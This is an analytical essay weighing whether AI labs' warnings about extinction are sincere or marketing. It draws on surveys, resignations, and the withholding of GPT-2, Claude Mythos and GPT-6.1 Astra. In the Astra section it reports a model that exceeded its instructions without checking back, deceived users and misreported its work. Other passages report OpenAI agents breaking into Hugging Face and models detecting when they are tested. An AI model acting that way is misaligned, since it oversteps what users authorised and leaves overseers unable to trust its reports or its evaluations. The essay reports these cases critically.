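### Warnings before the companies

In a 1951 lecture Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Nine years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener described what researchers now call the alignment problem. He warned in the journal Science that people might be too slow to interrupt a machine once it had started, so they had better be sure its purpose was the one they really wanted.

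I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Turing during the war, made the argument behind many of today's warnings. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at any intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this loop could be made up of people, AI agents and automated tests rather than one program rewriting itself, as long as each round of improvement helps with the next. Good had no product to advertise, since he was writing decades before any system could plausibly attempt this, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes.

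Good's paper also combines alarm and promotion. He opens by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early, and later says it would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

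Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. Within a few years he decided that superhuman AI could be fatal unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute depended on donations, so he had some financial interest in the subject. But DeepMind, the oldest of the frontier labs, wasn't founded until 2010. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August, and Altman praised it on his blog the following February.

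The founders of AI companies picked up the fear from people outside the industry, and it then helped create the industry. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who also donated to Yudkowsky's institute. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". But on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger.

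The early warnings can't explain why companies repeat the fear now, and Kayser-Bril's version of the charge could be true even if the companies didn't invent the fear.

### What researchers answer in surveys

Turing, Good and Yudkowsky were unusual people, so their fears may not be typical of the field. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. AI Impacts asked roughly half of the respondents how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%.

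They asked a different random group about a narrower event, in which people's inability to control AI causes the same outcome. Losing control is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so the narrower event can't be more likely. Yet the median answer was 10%, compared with the first group's much-quoted 5%. The two groups answered almost alike, since 47% of the first and 51% of the second gave at least a 10% chance. People tend to give round numbers, so this small difference was enough to double the median. The 5% is therefore a rough figure.

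The trend over time is more informative. AI Impacts also asks how likely "extremely bad" outcomes are if machines come to outperform people at every task, and the median answer was already 5% in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Between 2022 and 2023, as the heads of the labs began jointly warning about extinction, the share of researchers who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. If the companies' publicity had caused researchers' fear, we would expect that share to have risen.

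Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects criticisms of the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required respondents to assume that someone would build a machine better than humans at everything. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that junior people and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Others objected that AI Impacts had taken money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism.

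In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%. Activists therefore can't have produced the figure by replying in large numbers. But this also makes the figure less impressive, because someone who can't remember ever thinking about a subject may say 5% to mean "unlikely".

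The results looked very different when a survey asked another kind of question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on that survey, run from University College London in mid-2024. It asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than named hype (5.1%). Another 4% named alignment or control, and 10.6% named malicious use. The team invited 99,516 authors and gives a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

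The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, since a researcher can think extinction is possible and still worry more about other risks. AI Impacts asked about probability and found that many researchers take extinction seriously, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked about priorities and found that few put it first. Both teams may have found roughly what they expected, since AI Impacts had long studied extreme outcomes and O'Donovan's team thought public debate exaggerated them.

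The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50% from people who came to a Harvard event on the subject, compared with 5% from researchers on nearly the same question. Grace and colleagues cite lower estimates from a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues on the risk of extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events, and 3% among AI experts.

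Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he contacted. He found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Field recruited mostly from authors at a major conference, but he added some of his LinkedIn contacts and fellows from a safety programme. The people who knew least about AI safety were the least worried, and he concluded that the field should explain its ideas better. Another possible explanation is that people who already dismiss the danger may not read about it.

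In these surveys, researchers in industry seem to be less alarmed than academics, though they should be the most alarmed if selling AI made people preach doom. Field had only about 18 industry respondents, but they agreed more strongly than his academics that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the much larger London survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much. Most of these industry researchers probably don't work at frontier labs, where some of the most frightened people work.

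Researchers may have become more worried since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them more optimistic, and 39% preferred faster progress. The questions differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of how far opinion has moved.

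People outside AI research also worry. In 2023 Lina Khan, who was investigating technology companies as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security experts. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of them thought the chance of an AI catastrophe had reached the highest level they would accept to keep America's lead in AI. These experts don't sell chatbots, but the survey was supported by a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute.

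### What people gave up

Answering a survey costs almost nothing, and AI Impacts even paid people to do it. A sacrifice is better evidence of belief.

Daniel Kokotajlo is one of the clearest cases. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and threatened to take away his vested shares if he refused. He refused, though the shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After the press reported the policy, OpenAI dropped it and he kept the shares, but he couldn't have counted on that when he decided. His refusal shows that he cared a great deal about being free to criticise OpenAI. It is slightly weaker evidence of how likely he thought extinction was, since he could have had other complaints about the company.

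Kokotajlo later gained a large audience. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo published with colleagues at his nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. The group now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Few people in 2024 would have given up $1.7 million for a chance to write a popular scenario, even if a cynic could now say that the fame made up for the money.

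Geoffrey Hinton gave up less money. He was 75 when he left Google in May 2023, ten years after selling it his small company for $44 million, and he told interviewers that his age was one reason for leaving. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on Google. But he risked his reputation by saying that the work he was famous for might end in disaster. Yoshua Bengio made a similar reversal without leaving a company, moving his research toward safety and telling the BBC in 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Two years later he launched a safety nonprofit, LawZero, with about $30 million from donors, so the change also brought him funding.

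Some departures made people rich. Several OpenAI employees, including Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. They couldn't have known that investors would value the company at more than $1 trillion, but founding a company is not much of a sacrifice. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. Within a year, investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, wrote an alarming essay about the coming of superintelligence and then started an investment fund to profit from AI's growth. He may believe what he wrote, but warning about AI plainly didn't hurt his career.

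The table compares the main cases, leaving aside Jacob Coxon, who gave up Anthropic shares when he resigned in September 2026.

| Who | What they did | What they gave up or risked | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | A salary near the end of his career, and some reputation | A much larger audience |
| Yoshua Bengio | Moved his research to safety from 2023 | His earlier research programme | About $30 million for a nonprofit, and influence with governments |
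| Daniel Kokotajlo | Refused to sign OpenAI's agreement in 2024 | About $1.7 million in shares, which he kept in the end | An audience, and a nonprofit to run |
| Jan Leike | Criticised OpenAI's safety culture as he resigned in 2024 | His post as co-leader of a safety team | A job at Anthropic within weeks |
| Ilya Sutskever | Left OpenAI in 2024 | His post as chief scientist | A company that investors valued at $32 billion |
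| Mrinank Sharma | Left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was "in peril" | His pay, and any unvested shares, nine months before the share sale | Publicity; he spoke of studying poetry |
| More than 1,100 lab employees | Signed a statement in July 2026 | Very little | Attention for their request |

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that automated AI research could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Amodei signed it and that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The statement asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI, not to slow it now. Signing therefore put nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI in much danger of losing their job. Shengjia Zhao's signature is more surprising, because he is Meta's chief scientist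 and Meta's leaders had often dismissed such fears.

Some people went further that September without resigning. Neel Nanda, a researcher at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed "for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Pausing sets a company back in the race, so it is better evidence of fear than Pachocki's blog post. But any company might pause after an accident like that, even if it didn't fear extinction.

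### How independent the warners are

The more than a thousand signatures probably don't represent that many independent opinions. Labs that talk about danger attract people who already believe in it, and those people then work alongside others who agree. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, describes a Berkeley conference where lab executives, safety activists, funders and journalists mixed, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" just beneath the surface. People in such a small community could talk one another into a mistaken belief without anyone planning it. That wouldn't be a marketing campaign, and people who already share the fear would be a poor audience for one.

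Hinton and Bengio aren't independent of the labs' scientists either. In late September they joined researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", the process Good had described. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they urged governments to act. Critics could see this as the industry using the two scientists' fame, but the group may also have written together because they agreed about the danger. Both scientists had been giving similar warnings since 2023, so the labs didn't need to recruit them.

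Money connects many of the warners too. A fairly small group of donors has paid for MIRI, AI Impacts and much other research on AI risk, and some safety researchers work for the labs whose products they study. A researcher who said the danger was negligible might find it harder to get another grant. Grace replies that funding for her surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that she has written one of the best essays against the view that AI will kill everyone. Her reply is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to researchers whose grants are harder to get.

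The donors' money may have made the fear louder and better organised, so a limited form of the safety-campaign version could be true. But their money can't explain where the fear came from, because Turing, Wiener and Good were writing long before those donors had money to give. It also doesn't easily explain why survey respondents who had hardly thought about the subject still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

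Shared incentives could still explain why some companies repeat the warnings, but not why people who sell nothing give them. Nothing these people did supports the claim of a coordinated campaign. OpenAI threatened to take $1.7 million from Kokotajlo unless he promised to keep quiet about the company, which a firm that wanted its former staff to spread alarm would be unlikely to do. OpenAI may have wanted to control the alarm, welcoming talk of powerful machines but not of careless management. But if Kokotajlo had wanted to advertise for OpenAI, he could have signed the agreement and still praised the power of its models.

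The side-effect version fits best because, under it, people with and without a stake can share the same fear. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method that labs use to train chatbots on human ratings, left OpenAI in 2021 to start a research nonprofit. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. By November he thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and was calling for a pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. An investor who heard him might well conclude that AI was about to become enormously powerful and buy shares in a lab. But if governments took his advice, the labs would have to stop the work that investors were paying for.

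## Models described as too dangerous to release

AI labs sometimes hold back a model because they think it is too dangerous to release. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos in April 2026. The companies were worried about fake news, hacking and disobedient software, so none of these announcements was a doom warning. Critics still treat GPT-2 and Mythos as the clearest examples of fear used as advertising. Outsiders can often check warnings about a specific model, unlike a forecast of extinction, and holding back a product can cost a company money.

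### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening, the model could continue it for several paragraphs. One famous sample was about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI withheld the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam. Kherroubi Garcia compares OpenAI's statement with Anthropic's about Mythos.

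OpenAI published a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released larger versions in stages so that it and outside researchers could look for misuse between releases. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, followed on 5 November, less than nine months after OpenAI announced it.

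The restriction had already failed by then, because in August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published it. In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though its research partners had found some grounds for concern. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and in a Cornell University survey, readers gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. But the 774-million-parameter version had scored 6.72, so holding back the largest model for another eleven weeks can't have protected people from much.

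GPT-2 is now the standard example of a false alarm about AI. That description is fair, because the model did little harm. But OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse to expect, since later models made spam and fake articles much cheaper to write.

The case for a commercial motive is mostly about timing. OpenAI got far more attention than a text generator would normally have brought a small nonprofit. It set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July. However, OpenAI had no product to sell in February, and Microsoft had experts who could judge the technology themselves. The decision also annoyed many researchers, who mocked it and complained that they couldn't check the results. OpenAI later announced that it had found little misuse, which a company that depended on fear would have had some reason not to disclose.

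OpenAI's incentives changed in 2020, when it began selling access to GPT-3. It kept the model on its own computers, partly, it said, because this made misuse easier to stop. From then on, keeping a model private was both a precaution and the way OpenAI made money. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work and was closely involved with GPT-2, later helped to found Anthropic. The GPT-2 and Mythos announcements may therefore resemble each other because some of the same people kept the same beliefs about when to hold a model back, rather than because Anthropic copied a successful publicity stunt.

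### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said it had decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". Mythos was a general-purpose model, but its skill at programming made it good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said it had already used the model to find thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

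Anthropic gave access to the model to a group of selected organisations called Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Beyond the credits, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) that the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. Anthropic also published a 244-page "model card", a document describing a model's abilities and failures. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never published one for a model it wasn't selling to the public, and it announced no plans for a commercial release.

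A very long document about the powers of a product that hardly anyone can buy looks a bit like an advertisement. An essay in Quanta Magazine three days later compared such cards to the list of side effects in a drug commercial, arguing that they look like legally required warnings but that companies volunteer them.

The most specific complaint was that the document left out the evidence readers needed. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a security blog post, found the word "thousands" only once in the document's 244 pages, where it referred to transcripts Anthropic had reviewed. The cybersecurity section gave no count of zero-day flaws, no breakdown of their severity and no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real). The claim about thousands of flaws appeared only in the launch announcements.

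The error rate matters because a tool can find many flaws by reporting almost everything as one. If it reports 10,000 flaws and 9,000 are mistakes, it has found 1,000 real ones, but people must check ten reports for every flaw they fix. Anthropic had good reason not to describe unrepaired flaws, since attackers would have read the descriptions too, but it could have published an error rate without helping them.

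Later that month Thomas Germain of BBC Future collected the critics' views in *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. According to Tech Policy Lab, Emily Bender, who also thinks such talk distracts people from present harms, told him that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". This is a reasonable description of the claim about thousands of flaws, but it is less fair to the broader claim that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, because the British government's AI Security Institute tested that.

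The institute had early access to Mythos. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that the institute's job was to establish what the model could do, not to judge Anthropic's motives. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Airbus Protect (2026), a security consultancy, reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in 30% of its attempts.

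A 30% success rate is poor for a defender who needs reliable help, but attackers can often try again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance, an attacker would succeed at least once about 66% of the time with three attempts and about 97% of the time with ten. Real attackers would probably do worse, because a failed attempt can alert the victim and the same obstacle may stop the model every time.

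Some sceptics thought Mythos was only a small advance. Newport suggested in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that early independent tests made it look like Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, tuned to do better on a few benchmarks. He advised readers to discount almost entirely what AI companies say about their own products. Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta and founded an AI start-up, dismissed the reaction as "drama" and said that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results.

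The sceptics and the institute could both be partly right, because a small improvement at each step adds up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 32-step task about 3% of the time, while one that gets each step right 96.3% of the time will complete it about 30% of the time. Someone who tests single steps would call the second model slightly better, but someone worried about complete attacks would call it ten times as dangerous. Newport's advice to wait for outside tests was sensible, but the institute's test supported Anthropic more than it supported him.

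Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He compared the company to someone who says they have built a bomb and are about to drop it on you, then offers to sell you a bomb shelter. The comparison is partly right, because Anthropic did offer to sell protection against a kind of attack that its own model made easier. But it holds only if the danger wouldn't have existed without Anthropic. Within four months OpenAI had a model that worried it for the same reason, so software makers would soon have needed the protection anyway. Altman also runs Anthropic's main competitor and had given frightening warnings of his own for years. His accusation is therefore weak evidence about why Anthropic restricted the model, though a competitor may well understand the commercial appeal of doing so.

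Kherroubi Garcia similarly describes Project Glasswing as an attempt to show that only Anthropic could be trusted with such tools. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that "no single organization can do this alone" and gave governments, researchers and other developers a part in the work. Such statements are easy to make, but giving a government institute the chance to contradict its claims is riskier, and would be an odd choice for a company that knew it was exaggerating.

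On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. It had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had recently said no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic also launched Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and worked with the US government on that release.

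Anthropic took only nine weeks to go from saying that no safeguards were good enough to selling a public version. It may have solved the problem quickly, or it may have overstated the problem in April. It is also possible that the danger hadn't changed much but Anthropic had more to lose by waiting, because competitors were catching up.

### The shortage of computing capacity

Another explanation for the restriction in April is that Anthropic didn't have enough computers to offer Mythos to everyone. In late March the company accidentally exposed a draft announcement of the model on its website. According to the draft, Mythos was very expensive to run and would be very expensive to use, and Anthropic was trying to make it much more efficient before any general release. That same week the company tightened its subscribers' limits on using Claude at busy times. Peter Wildeford, who forecasts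 AI developments, concluded from the draft that cost was probably one reason for the delay.

If a shortage was the real reason, then the talk of danger made a supply problem sound like a sign of enormous power and great responsibility. A company has an obvious motive to prefer that story. But Anthropic could have rationed Mythos in simpler ways, by raising the price or putting customers on a waiting list. Instead it chose organisations that look after important software, and offered them credits. At list prices $100 million would pay for 800 billion tokens of output, which is a lot to give away if computing capacity is the only worry. (The credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million, since the list price presumably includes a profit.)

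The June releases are harder to explain by capacity alone. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out together, and according to *Behold Mythos!* only Fable 5 had safety classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. The two versions probably cost about the same to run, so fear of misuse, rather than a shortage of computers, explains why Anthropic gave the public only the filtered one.

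Both reasons probably played a part in April. The leaked draft mentioned the cost of running Mythos, but it also described a model far ahead of others at hacking and a plan to give defenders early access. Anthropic may not have had to choose between safety and sales until it had enough capacity to serve everyone. If so, the restriction cost it less than nine weeks of sales and is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears.

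### GPT-6.1 Astra

Altman's own company soon gave a similar warning. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its coming model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it said it was pausing some work on models. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two companies coordinating their messages would not have responded so differently. Anthropic's position also became awkward when its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down less than a month later.

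OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" and said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Within four weeks OpenAI had gone from public alarm about a model to lavish promotion of it, which to a critic looks like the alternation at its most cynical. In the meantime, though, OpenAI had also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to its *Path to Astra*. The company says it used the time to isolate its training systems better, monitor them more closely and strengthen its alignment training.

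On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Wall Street Journal had reported this earlier that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them accurately what work it had done. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* cites the Journal as reporting that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always disclose its actions accurately. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

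The timing was inconvenient for OpenAI, which was to hold its annual developer conference the next day and could have announced the model there, as Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. That headline also shows why this case differs from Mythos. A model that can break into almost anything may impress investors, but hardly anyone wants to pay for one that exceeds its instructions and then misleads them about it.

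Outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's account, because the company never released the model to the public. OpenAI also didn't need to fear AI much to make this decision. Any software company might delay an assistant that ignores its instructions and misreports its work, simply because it is a bad product. Jain mentioned that the new model was less "lazy" than its predecessor, which sounds more like ordinary quality control than an effort to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI may still have gained something by calling the problem one of safety, because Altman had backed a slower pace of development 16 days earlier and this was a chance to show that he meant it.

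The delay probably did OpenAI little harm. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers already had a new flagship model. OpenAI also kept working on its other products, publishing a safety report for updated versions of two smaller models on 7 October (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026) and another for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

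OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it the company's "new frontier model for your hardest projects". It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Whether or not OpenAI built it from the shelved version, customers got the next Astra about two and a half to seven weeks later than planned. That delay was a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a product for good, though a few weeks can matter when several labs are racing.

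EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity. In August, the possibility of such a rating had alone slowed a release. Better safeguards, which OpenAI had spent the autumn working on, might justify the change. But a customer who remembers the August warning could fairly ask what "Critical" means if the company sells the model anyway.

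### Motive when the danger is real, and when it isn't

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Danger the company described** | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Hacking by users | Exceeding instructions and misreporting work |
| **Would that quality attract buyers?** | Yes, if they want fluent text | Yes, if they want a skilled programmer | No |
| **Wait for public access** | Under nine months | Nine weeks, for a version with safeguards | Never released; a successor came seven weeks after the cancellation |
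| **Outside evidence** | Little misuse, and graduates soon copied it | A government test confirmed unusual skill at hacking | None from public use |
| **Likely gain** | Publicity for a young nonprofit | Publicity, and ties with large customers | A reputation for caution |
| **Likely cost** | Ridicule from researchers | Some lost sales, fewer if computers were scarce | A few weeks' delay and some bad headlines |

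When a danger proves real, the company that warned about it wasn't hyping that danger, but the warning may still have been marketing. A true warning can be better marketing than a false one, because outside tests can confirm it, and their results are more persuasive than the company's own claims. Mythos is therefore evidence against critics who said that Anthropic had invented the danger, but it doesn't tell us much about whether Anthropic would have kept quiet if the warning had been bad for business.

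A predicted danger that doesn't appear is just as ambiguous. Suppose a lab holds back every model that it thinks has at least a 10% chance of causing serious harm. If its estimates are accurate, as many as nine out of ten of its alarms will be false, even though it was honest every time. We should therefore expect a record of false alarms from a careful company as well as from a manipulative one. They would differ in how they described the risk beforehand. OpenAI's statement about Astra in August, "We cannot rule it out", fits a 10% chance much better than a flat claim that a model is too dangerous.

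An alarm that seems false can have been a successful precaution, if the delay gave people time to prepare. A company could say this about any alarm, so the claim needs evidence. For Mythos, one could count the serious flaws that Project Glasswing's members repaired before Fable 5 came out, and ask how many of them other tools would have found. For GPT-2, the claim looks weak, because the graduates' copy was available for more than two months before OpenAI released the original, and little misuse followed.

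How a company holds back a model is better evidence of its motive than whether the danger was real. It is a good sign if the company gives independent testers access before launch, publishes its error rates and admits faults that make the product less attractive. Anthropic gave independent testers early access to Mythos but did not publish its error rates, and OpenAI admitted faults of this kind in GPT-6.1 Astra. On this evidence, the shared-incentive version explains the style of the Mythos launch fairly well, with its enormous document and uncounted thousands of flaws, but explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra less well.

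None of the three cases reveals much about whether executives fear extinction. Keeping a model from customers helps if the danger is misuse by customers, but an AI could escape control from inside the company, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Path to Astra*. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but she described the "extremely high bar" as the one for models that it ships to users. Someone who mainly feared losing control would want the bar to be at least as high before the company used the model itself. OpenAI's two-week halt in training, which hardly any customer would have noticed, is therefore better evidence of fear than any of the three decisions not to release a model.

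## The Coxon resignation and two opposite charges of coordination

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could kill everyone. Within about two weeks, critics were offering two opposite explanations. Some said the alarm served the AI companies, which were about to sell shares. Others said effective altruists had staged it to get those same companies regulated.

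### From the thread to CNN

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text before anyone teaches it how to behave. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", Stanciuc (2026) reported the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said he was leaving the industry. Coxon thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, but Stanciuc stresses that he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped.

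Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He thought the public was hearing too little. Many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", according to the extracts in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). The marketing theory predicts the opposite, since a company using fear as marketing would want its staff to sound more frightened in public than they are in private.

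The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprint of Coxon's interview with TIME, reported that the first post had more than 90 million views within a day. Writing in Fortune on 10 September, Forlini (2026) put the figure at over 150 million. By the morning of 13 September, the post had 169 million views and 790,000 likes, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the same person can be counted more than once.

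Forlini complained that Coxon hadn't told anyone what to do about the danger. That is a little unfair, because Coxon's sixth post suggested that the answer "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", though he didn't say how a ban would work.

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". The company was more guarded, telling CBS that it had some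 of the strongest safeguards in the industry. OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets.

Coxon spent 9 September giving interviews. He told TIME that he left because he had concluded that things were speeding up and were "not under control", not because of any single breakthrough. He told Axios that AI models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less reliable. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, although he feared that it would. That seems to conflict with his first post, which said that neither company was acting responsibly. He may have meant that taking part in the race is irresponsible in itself, but many readers of the post probably assumed he had seen something worse.

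Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. Then on 12 September, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

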